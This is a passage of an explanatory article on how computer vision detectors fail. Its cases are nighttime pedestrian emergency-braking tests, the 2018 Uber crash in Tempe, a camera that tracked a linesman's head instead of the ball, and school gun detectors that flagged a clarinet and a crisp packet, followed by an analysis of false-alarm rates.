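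For *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. The dummy crossed from the near side of the road in some runs and from the far side in others.

The dummy wore one of four outfits: black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and major joints. The jacket and strips were retroreflective, meaning they send light back towards its source, so they look very bright from a car with its headlights on. The researchers tested each outfit with no road lighting, at 10 lux, and at 20 lux, the level that federal guidance recommends for crosswalks. The cars used low beams, except in some extra runs that used high beams with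 the dummy in black.

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the CX-5 in 88%. The Forester hit it in only one of 53. These rates depend on the mix of outfits and lighting that the researchers chose, so they don't estimate how often the cars would hit real pedestrians. The table shows the average speed reduction with low beams for the CR-V and CX-5. An average below 100% means the car hit the dummy in at least one run.

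| Outfit | Honda, no lighting | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, no lighting | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reflective strips made the Mazda's automatic braking worse under 20 lux of lighting. The car cut its speed by 84% for the dummy in black clothes, but didn't slow down when the same clothes had strips on them.

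The effect of bright or reflective clothes depended on the car and the lighting. The Honda performed best with white clothes once there was some road lighting. In the dark, the Mazda slowed by 53% for the reflective jacket, compared with 30% for black clothes. At 20 lux, it slowed more for black than for either the jacket or white.

The systems sometimes did worse in brighter light. The Honda's speed reduction for white clothes fell from 95% at 10 lux to 62% at 20 lux, and the Mazda's fell slightly as the lighting increased. Kidd and Spivey still write that they found no evidence that road lighting made the systems worse. This is defensible because the samples are small. They usually stopped after two clear successes or two clear failures in a row, so each figure in the table averages only four or five runs. One complete failure in four runs lowers the average by 25 points, and the Honda's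 whole drop could come from one or two bad runs.

The zero results for the reflective strips are much better supported. Each of the two cars drove at the dummy wearing the strips about a dozen times, from both sides of the road and at all three lighting levels, and never slowed.

### Why the strips work on drivers

When a person wears dark clothes at night, a driver may see only the reflective parts. A reflective vest then looks like a bright patch that could be a sign or a bin. Reflective strips at the wrists, elbows, knees and ankles show how the body moves. The ankles swing in turn, each stays a fixed distance from its knee, and the arms swing in time with the legs. People very quickly recognise this pattern as a person walking, even when they can't see the body itself, an ability psychologists call biological motion perception.

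A driver can recognize a person from reflective strips by seeing the strips move together over time. A detector that processes one image at a time gets only a few bright bars at odd angles, with no information about how they move. Software can track objects from one frame to the next, but in many systems it starts only after the detector has found something. The strips may therefore give the software much less useful information than they give a driver.

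This explains why the strips might not help a camera, but not why the Mazda slowed for the dummy in plain black and didn't respond when it wore the strips.

### Glare, a broken outline or missing training data

IIHS did not establish why the two cars struggled. Kidd told Streetsblog USA that he couldn't explain it exactly (*Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People*), although IIHS quotes him as saying that the strips "probably confounded their sensors".

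Glare is one possible explanation. The camera sits fairly close to the headlights, so it receives much of the light that the strips reflect. If the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the rest of the body looks darker in the picture. But the jacket has a much larger reflective area than the strips, so it should cause more glare, and in the dark the Mazda slowed more for the jacket than for plain black clothes. Glare alone therefore explains the Mazda's results less well than the Honda's, which did not slow for either the strips or the jacket. Testing the strips with high beams would have been a useful check, since more light from the car should cause more glare, but the researchers used high beams only with black clothes.

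Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have processed the strips as "a segmented form rather than a complete human form". White clothes light up the whole body, the jacket lights up the upper half, and the strips light up only fragments. The Honda's results under road lighting follow this order fairly well, but the Mazda slowed more for the jacket than for white clothes at every lighting level. A broken outline also doesn't fully explain the results at 20 lux, where the Mazda could evidently detect the black clothes between the strips. Glare and the broken outline may both contribute, if glare from the strips darkens the rest of the body and leaves only the fragments visible.

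The third possible explanation is the training data. It may have included few night-time pictures of people with bright strips on dark clothes, and many of reflective posts, signs and barriers. By the same reasoning as for pedestrians with straight arms, a detector should then treat isolated bright strips as background. The strips would be evidence against a person, which could explain why adding them is worse than adding nothing. The carmakers haven't published their training data, so nobody outside the companies can check.

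Kidd and Spivey also raise the possibility that standard test dummies encourage carmakers to design for a narrow range of appearances. In IIHS's usual test, the adult and child dummies both wear black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V had earned IIHS's second-highest rating, "advanced", in the earlier night-time version of that test.

### Braking systems and detectors

Kidd and Spivey measured the car's speed but didn't have the detector's boxes, labels or confidence scores. For a car to stop, its sensors have to capture the person, its software has to detect them and predict that they will be in the way, and another program has to determine that the danger justifies braking. The car might not slow down because the detector missed the person, mislabeled them or gave them a low confidence score, or because the braking program didn't brake for something the detector had found.

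A second test shows that this last possibility is real. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the US motoring organisation AAA, recorded collision warnings as well as braking. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 gave a warning in all five runs, usually about 25 metres away, so it had presumably detected the dummy each time. It never applied its automatic brakes. In three runs it stopped or passed just short of the dummy, because the car slows by itself when the driver releases the accelerator. In the other two it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h.

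The two measurements also treat timing differently. At 40 km/h, a car braking at about 1 g, close to the limit on dry asphalt, needs a little over 6 metres to stop. In one of AAA's night runs, a Honda Accord began braking 5.9 metres from the dummy and hit it at 17.5 km/h. In another, it began braking at 8.9 metres and stopped 1.1 metres short of the dummy. It had braked about a quarter of a second earlier, which is seven or eight frames of ordinary video. A detector that missed the dummy in those frames but found it in every later one would still score well on a test that counts frames, even though the car hit the dummy.

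Conversely, a car can avoid hitting a pedestrian even if its detector labels them a cyclist, as long as it brakes in time. Braking tests therefore measure danger to pedestrians better than label accuracy does, but they are a poor way to find out what the detector got wrong. The label matters more when the software uses it to predict where an object will go, as in the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

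### What the Subaru's success shows

The Forester stopped for the dummy wearing reflective strips in all but one run, so the strips don't inevitably defeat automatic braking. As Kidd told Streetsblog USA, "It can be done." The Forester was a 2023 car on sale to the public, and it faced the same dummy and lighting as the others. Adding radar isn't enough by itself to solve the problem. Kidd and Spivey write that two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that failed must have had it.

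It is less clear that Subaru has solved the recognition problem. Its system measures distance by comparing the pictures from two cameras, which might let it detect a solid object in the road without first recognising it as a person. The Forester also seems to have better automatic braking in general. Fleet Forward's *Few Small SUVs Performed Well in Crash Prevention Test* reports that the Forester was the only one of ten small SUVs to earn a "good" rating in an IIHS test of braking for other vehicles. The CR-V was rated "acceptable" and the CX-5 "poor".

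The Forester's one collision was also more serious than IIHS's account suggests. It happened with the strips and 10 lux of lighting, and IIHS writes that the car still slowed by more than 80%. But 82% is the average for that combination, including the runs where the car stopped completely. Kidd and Spivey give an average speed reduction of 98% over all 53 runs. If the car stopped completely in 52 of them, it can't have slowed by more than about 20% in the remaining one, so its only failure was close to complete. That this happened with the strips could easily be chance, because about a quarter of the car's runs used them.

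### Tests with road workers' clothing

Real safety clothing usually has its strips on bright orange or yellow fabric. Kidd and Spivey thought this fabric might preserve the outline of the body, but left the question to later research. AAA's test, published in October 2025, partly answers it. AAA used a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that met the US standard for high-visibility clothing (ANSI Class 3). It drove each of four newer cars at the dummy at 25 mph, five times per condition. The table shows how many collisions the cars avoided at night, with low beams and no street lighting.

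| Car | Ordinary clothes | High-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Across all four cars, the clothing made almost no difference, with 12 collisions avoided in ordinary clothes and 13 in high-visibility ones. But the Accord gave no warning and didn't brake in any of the five runs with high-visibility clothes, though it responded in three of the five with ordinary clothes. If the clothes had no effect on which of the ten runs got a response, all three responses would fall in the ordinary-clothes group about 8% of the time. This is weak evidence on its own, but it matches the CR-V's failures with both reflective outfits.

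In daylight, the Accord, Camry and Malibu avoided every collision, whichever kind of clothing was used. The Accord's problem therefore seems to occur only in the dark, which fits reflected headlights as the cause better than the colour or cut of the clothes.

### Advice, ratings and rules

Neither carmaker offered a technical explanation. Mazda told Streetsblog USA that its engineers were already using the results, focusing especially on pedestrians at night. Honda said it would analyse IIHS's testing, which it called "non-standard", to improve future models.

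Kidd said that governments should keep advising pedestrians to wear reflective strips, because drivers can see them and react. The results mostly support him. On an unlit road with low beams, the CR-V didn't slow for any of the outfits, so wearing strips made its braking no worse. The CX-5 cut its speed by 30% for plain black but didn't slow for the strips, so wearing them involved a trade-off. But an alert driver who sees the strips in time can avoid the collision altogether.

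Kidd and Spivey recommended that testing organisations vary the dummy's clothes. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, has since taken a step in this direction. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) gives credit for coping with people whose colour, accessories or shape differ from the standard dummy's. When a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, this is one of ten factors that share the points for robustness. The carmaker supplies the evidence from real-world driving, and the protocol doesn't provide for a track test to check it. The protocol also accepts evidence that the system can "detect and classify objects", but the Tesla's daytime runs suggest that this doesn't guarantee the car will brake.

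In the US, IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes a rating based mainly on how much a car slows. Both adult pedestrian scenarios are now run in the dark. For 2026, a car needs a "good" rating in this test to earn IIHS's top award, Top Safety Pick+. This gives carmakers a reason to improve performance at night, though not necessarily for pedestrians in unusual clothing.

A federal rule, amended in Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires automatic braking for pedestrians on all new light vehicles. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) moved to extend carmakers' deadline to comply. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the deadline would move from September 2029 to September 2031, and quotes the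 agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposes the extension as an unnecessary delay in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026).

Automatic braking at 25 mph has improved considerably in AAA's tests. In 2019, earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy in all 16 night runs, while the newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20. But the rule covers pedestrian braking at car speeds up to 45 mph, where a car needs more than three times the distance to stop. The detector would have to find the person from much farther away, when they take up far less of the image.

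## The pedestrian with a bicycle in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her and tracked her until the impact, but the software kept changing its label for her and never labelled her as a pedestrian. It used the labels to predict where she would go, and it never predicted that she would walk across the car's path.

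### The last 5.6 seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. The table follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h), and Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. "Other" means an unknown object.

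| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
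| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Early press accounts gave a simpler sequence. Fortune (2018), reporting the NTSB's preliminary findings, said the system classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. This omits the system's switching back and forth between labels, which contributed heavily to its failure.

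### How a new label erased her movements

The software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new.

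By 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg had walked roughly 3 metres sideways since the radar first detected her, going by the lane widths in the NTSB's report. That movement is hard to mistake for travelling along a lane. But the software had stopped using her earlier positions when it changed her label to "vehicle" 0.3 seconds before, and she had moved only about half a metre since then. From this short history and the goal it assigned to vehicles, it predicted that she would continue along the lane next to the car's.

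A steady wrong label might therefore have done less harm than a changing one. If the software had labelled her "vehicle" throughout, it would have recorded several seconds of her sideways movement, which could have outweighed the goal. The NTSB doesn't explain how the software weighed the two, so this is only a possibility.

The software also assigned no goal to objects labeled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Researchers often want detectors to answer "unknown" instead of guessing, but here that answer led the software to treat a walking woman as a stationary object at a safe distance.

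At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the software again labelled her "other". It planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the software labelled her "bicycle". It now placed her fully in the car's path, only because she was already there.

### Pedestrians away from crosswalks

Many reports claimed that the car couldn't label anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk* (McCausland, 2019) quotes the claim from an unnamed NTSB document, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* repeats it.

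The claim is probably wrong. According to the NTSB's final report, the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" but didn't assign them the goal of crossing the road when they were away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, adds that the software could still predict such a pedestrian's path from their speed and direction, as long as it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. This suggests that the software could use the pedestrian label away from crosswalks.

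The journalists' mistake is partly understandable, because both NTSB reports also contain a sentence that seems to support it. That sentence gives the lack of a crosswalk as a reason the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) avoided the problem by quoting only the next part, that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

Briefly labeling her a pedestrian would have helped little, because the software assigned pedestrians no goal on that stretch of road and would have discarded her tracking history at the next change of label. If it had kept that label, the software could probably have worked out that she was crossing.

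Uber expected pedestrians to cross there. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare the human operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The missing goal was a flaw in the software's design, and more training pictures of people with bicycles wouldn't have fixed it.

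### Why the labels were wrong

The NTSB attributes the first "vehicle" label to radar and all the later labels to lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The system also used cameras to classify objects, but in the forward camera's recording, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. Her dark coat and the lack of reflectors on the bicycle's wheels may have made her harder to see in the camera images, but they can't easily explain the lidar's labels, since lidar supplies its own light.

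The NTSB also did not establish why the system failed to recognise Herzberg. A person pushing a bicycle is shaped partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, and the software had no label for the combination. Many photo-based detectors could report "person" and "bicycle" together, but the crash data show only one label at a time for Herzberg. This might explain why the software labelled her a bicycle, but not why it labelled her a vehicle.

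Distance is a more likely explanation for the first errors. The lidar had a range of a little over 100 metres, and the car first registered her at about 100 metres, so it probably had very few measurements of her shape. Distance can't explain all the errors, because the label was still wrong when she was 22 metres away. People with bicycles may also have been rare in the training data, but the NTSB's reports don't describe that data.

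### How far the car needed to stop

The software limited its own braking to 7 m/s² (0.71 g). A car braking at a constant rate stops in a distance equal to its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 45 mph (20.1 m/s), that is 20.1² / 14, or about 29 metres.

The real distance was longer because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Deceleration could rise by at most 5 m/s² each second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum. In an emergency, the software first suppressed braking for one second. The table adds these delays one at a time.

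| Braking from 45 mph | Distance to stop |
|---|---|
| 7 m/s² immediately | 28.9 m |
| Gradual build-up to 7 m/s² | 42.4 m |
| One-second wait, then gradual build-up | 62.5 m |

The car was about 107 metres from Herzberg when the radar detected her. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision and, based on its recorded speeds, about 50 metres away at 2.6 seconds. If the software had predicted at any of these moments that she would cross, the car could have stopped within its normal limits. The one-second wait wouldn't have applied, because the software treated a situation as an emergency only if avoiding a collision required exceeding those limits.

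The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away (24 if it had held a constant 45 mph). Even immediate braking at 7 m/s² would not have stopped it in time. The software therefore began a one-second wait, during which it was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path while the operator could take over. Uber had added the wait because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

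IEEE Spectrum reports that the system alerted the operator at the start of this second, but the NTSB says the alert came at the end, 0.2 seconds before impact. The software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. It therefore sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown, which may not have begun before the operator took the wheel. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed somewhat earlier, but only because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction.

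Together, these rules made the car likely to do almost nothing in a real emergency. Once the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, another second at almost full speed could hardly help, unless the alarm was false or the person got out of the way.

If the software had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its usual limits, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph instead of 39. Tempe police found that the car could brake much harder than this, at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Full braking might therefore have just prevented the collision, but the margin of about a metre is too small to rely on.

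The car also had Volvo's automatic braking, which can respond to pedestrians and cyclists, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 versions, this slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. However, in a British track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the system also avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

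### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause, not the label errors. It attributed that failure to her personal phone, which distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

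The operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her last glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction around that time. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

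An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. Four days later, police drove the same car towards an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle, and the driver saw her from 637 feet (194 metres). The test was easier because the driver was travelling at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for. The NTSB separately estimated from the shape of the road that a driver who noticed Herzberg as the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before the impact, would have had 1.9 seconds to begin full braking. This estimate is cautious because it allows as much time for braking as the car needs to stop, and a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover in that time without braking.

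Uber had made this kind of inattention more likely. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two operators to one. Uber filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that Uber's self-driving division had no separate operational safety division, no safety manager and no formal safety plan. This operator had already driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

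Marc Green, who writes on human factors in accidents, objects to naming the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. He argues that so many uneventful trips were bound to reduce her vigilance. This argument has some support in the NTSB's conclusion that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures and tend to get worse as failures become rarer. But watching a television show is more than a lapse of vigilance, and Uber's rules prohibited using a phone. The operator's conduct and the company's reliance on a single person can both have been causes.

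The NTSB's findings still include the label errors, as a limitation whose risks Uber should have anticipated and managed. A system in development will inevitably mislabel some people. In Tempe the error was fatal because the path prediction depended on the label, the software suppressed braking, Volvo's system was off and the operator wasn't watching.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. By then, it had changed the software so that an object kept its tracking history when its label changed, and so that a pedestrian anywhere on the road could be assigned the goal of crossing it. The first change is perhaps more important, because it makes the prediction of an object's path depend less on labeling the object correctly.

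The company also removed the one-second wait, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and let braking build up four times as fast. With maximum braking unchanged at 7 m/s², the faster build-up lets a car travelling at 45 mph stop in about 32 metres instead of 42. Uber also lowered its maximum test speed to 25 mph, at which the car can stop in about 11 metres.

After Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency, it kept Volvo's automatic braking on. Each car again carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Laing (2020) reports in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* that Uber also promised in August 2020 to publish more safety information.

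Uber tested a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that the new version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It also predicted that she would cross and began braking in time to prevent the collision. This suggests that the sensors had recorded enough for a correct label well before the crash. But Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, and the new version also contained other changes. The result therefore can't show how much better labels and keeping the tracking history each contributed to the improvement, or how well the software would recognise other people with unfamiliar outlines.

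## A bald head taken for a ball and a clarinet taken for a rifle

Uber's software could assign several labels, but other systems detect only one kind of object, such as a football or a gun. They typically err by detecting that object where there is only a person. In October 2020, a ball-tracking camera in Inverness followed a linesman's bald head instead of the ball. In December 2025, a school in Florida went into lockdown after a detection system mistook a clarinet for a rifle.

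### The linesman's head

Covid rules kept fans out of Inverness Caledonian Thistle's stadium, so the Scottish Professional Football League streamed the home match against Ayr United with an unmanned Pixellot camera. According to the Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*, the camera's program was meant to follow the light-coloured ball. The sun was shining on the head of John McCrossan, an assistant referee, and the camera kept panning to him. Viewers missed some of the play, including the build-up to Ayr's goal.

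The commentator explained the problem and apologised. Some fans, who had paid £10 to watch, suggested that bald linesmen wear hats or wigs. One complained of seeing the ball for only half the match, while the league described "a few brief instances of wandering cameras". In STV News' *Camera confuses linesman's bald head for ball during match* (2020), Pixellot said it knew about "the issue with linesman" and was working on it for the next game, but gave no technical explanation.

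A football is about 22 cm across, roughly the size of a head, and in a wide shot both are small, pale, round patches. The camera also always has to point somewhere, which may matter as much as the resemblance. Suppose it follows whichever region has the highest "ball" score, and that the ball usually scores 0.8 and the head 0.5. If a player hides the ball and its score falls to 0.3, the camera turns to the head. This would explain why it followed McCrossan only intermittently, though Pixellot may well use a different rule.

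Ignoring everything outside the pitch might not have fixed the problem. McCrossan was on the main stand's side. From a camera 10 metres up in that stand and 15 metres away from him, a head 1.8 metres above the ground appears against grass about 3.3 metres beyond him, inside the pitch. The software could instead reject any "ball" at the top of a "person" box, but then it might lose the real ball whenever a player headed it.

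### The clarinet

ZeroEyes sells software that searches security camera footage for guns. On 9 December 2025, the company alerted police to a suspected gunman at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The alert described a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "held in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025).

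The school locked down and an officer searched the classrooms. Dispatchers then told him that, on a closer look at the image, the rifle might be a musical instrument. He found the student, who had a clarinet, hiding with others in the band room. The boy was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest, according to the police report quoted in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*. He had dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas dress-up day, and said he hadn't realised that the way he was holding the clarinet would set off an alert. Police took no further action.

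ZeroEyes employs people with military or police experience to check each image its software flags before anyone alerts the police, and they passed this one on. The company's co-founder, Sam Alaimo, told The Washington Post, "We don't think we made an ..." The superintendent told a parent that the system had worked as intended, and the principal asked families to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

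The detector labeled a clarinet as a gun, which is a false detection by any ordinary definition. But Alaimo was defending the decision to send police, which could still have been reasonable given the picture.

### Whether the costume mattered

The costume probably influenced the reviewers, since the alert mentioned the camouflage. Alaimo said the image strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad", a judgement about the whole scene and not just the object. Camouflage doesn't indicate whether a long dark tube is a rifle, but it can reasonably affect a guess about who is holding it. It should count for much less on a dress-up day, but a reviewer in a remote office may not have known it was one.

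It's unknown whether the costume influenced the software. Developers usually train these systems on pictures of people holding guns. If many of those people are soldiers or hunters, the network could learn to treat camouflage as a sign of a gun, much as YOLOv10 seems to have learned to treat foliage as a sign of a bird. The pose could also have led the software to mistake the clarinet for a gun, with or without the costume.

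ZeroEyes could test whether the costume contributed to the false alarm by filming the student again with the clarinet at his shoulder in ordinary clothes, with it in a playing position in costume, and with it at his shoulder in costume. If the "gun" score for the clarinet at his shoulder were just as high in ordinary clothes as in costume, the costume would have added nothing to the software's error. ZeroEyes could measure the costume's effect on human reviewers by showing them the same pictures without telling them that the software had flagged anything.

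### The crisp packet

Another company's system had caused a much worse encounter two months earlier. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's gun detection software flagged him at 7:04 pm. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled the alert by 7:06, but the principal reported it to the school's police officer anyway at 7:17, and the first officer arrived at 7:23.

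According to the students' lawsuit, as reported in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers then ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. One officer thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". A month later Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where it had happened, his grandfather told The Baltimore Banner.

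The packet may not have been the main cause. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, as quoted by The Baltimore Banner, attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers". An Omnilert spokesperson mentioned the lighting on the packet.

The inspector general also found that the principal hadn't noticed the cancellation, which a user could overlook when enlarging the image on a phone. The district's reviewers had correctly rejected the alert within two minutes, but the boys ended up in handcuffs because the correction didn't reach the person who acted on the alert.

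Allen is Black, and his family believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, partly on the grounds that the software doesn't consider race. That reason isn't conclusive, because a detector can make more mistakes about one group even if it has no label for that group. A better test would compare false alerts per hour of footage for Black and white students.

### What a short label list does

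Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes detection systems in schools that label people and dogs as well as guns, so their label lists probably have more than one entry. But if a list has no label for clarinets, the system can only label a clarinet "gun" or treat it as background. Its gun score then depends on how much more it resembles a gun than it resembles walls, lockers and the rest of the background. With a larger list, the clarinet could get other wrong labels, like the sharks that were labelled as aeroplanes.

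With only "gun" and background, softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the difference between the two raw scores:

confidence of gun = e^g / (e^g + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g − b)))

Suppose the detector gives the clarinet a raw score of 2 for "gun" and 0 for "background", which makes its confidence in "gun" 0.88. If the developers add a "clarinet" label and it scores 4, the confidence in "gun" falls to 0.12.

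With separate sigmoids, the extra label would leave the "gun" score at 0.88. A "person" label wouldn't have stopped the detector from taking McCrossan's head for a ball either, because his head would still have its own candidate box, like the animals on the knitwear.

### Training on look-alike objects

Developers can also add pictures of clarinets to the training data without adding a "clarinet" label. If the pictures contain no "gun" box, training penalises any high "gun" score on them. These examples, which engineers call hard negatives, should reduce false alarms for clarinets and probably for similar objects.

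This method suits football because a pitch contains few things that look like a ball. Pixellot could cover most of them by collecting examples of bald heads, white boots and penalty spots. Students carry a far greater variety of objects and hold them in many ways. Before the Kenwood incident, a developer probably wouldn't have thought to include a crisp packet held at hip level.

Look-alike training might also make the detector miss more guns. A small pistol in a closed hand may show as little as Allen's packet did, so lowering the score for one could lower it for the other. Still, the footage evidently contained enough information to do better than the software did, since people rejected the Kenwood alert within two minutes and the dispatchers in Florida suspected an instrument once they looked again.

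TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School let CurvePoint collect data from its students for months to train a detector on site, but the system still confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The superintendent said its accuracy was "not near 95%". This is weak evidence about cameras, because CurvePoint's sensors use Wi-Fi signals to look for concealed weapons.

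### Why most alarms are false when guns are rare

Even a very accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if it hardly ever encounters a gun. Take a hypothetical school district whose cameras record 10 million views a year of somebody holding an object. Ten of these show a gun. The software flags 90% of guns and only one in 10,000 harmless objects. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

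P(gun | alarm) = (0.9 × 10) / (0.9 × 10 + 0.0001 × 9,999,990) = 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

So more than 99% of the alarms are false, even though the software is right about 99.99% of harmless objects. The table also includes human reviewers, who in this example never dismiss a real gun.

| Stage | Guns | Harmless objects | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 9 | 1,000 | 99% |
| Reviewers dismiss 96% of false alarms | 9 | 40 | 82% |
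| Reviewers dismiss 80% of false alarms | 9 | 200 | 96% |

If guns appeared in one view a year instead of ten, the share of alerts that are false would rise from 82% to 98%, even with the same software and reviewers. Finding every gun instead of 90% of them would lower the share only from 82% to 80%. Flagging one harmless object in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000 would lower it to 31%.

The same arithmetic applies to confidence scores. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports the lawsuit's claim that Omnilert's software gave a 90% probability that there was a gun at Kenwood. If such scores are accurate for the training pictures, 90% means odds of 9 to 1 there. If guns are 1,000 times rarer in a school than in those pictures, the odds fall to 9 to 1,000, a probability of slightly under 1%. Someone who receives an alert marked "90%" is unlikely to make that correction.

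Baltimore County's real figures look similar, but they measure how often a flag required notifying police, not how often the detector was right. Matthews reports that the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts passed on to the district required notifying police. Together, that is fewer than one flag in 2,500. Matthews points out that the lawsuit is wrong to conclude from this that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects worth a closer look. Omnilert says on its website that reviewers also dismissed alerts about police officers, cadets and stage props. A flag on a police officer's pistol is a correct detection, even though nobody needs to respond to it.

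### Whether to send police on a doubtful alert

Alaimo argues that in a case like the clarinet, it is better to send police than not to. This can be true even if most alerts are false. If p is the probability that the gun is real, B is the harm that a response would prevent, and C is the harm done by a false alarm, then sending police is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

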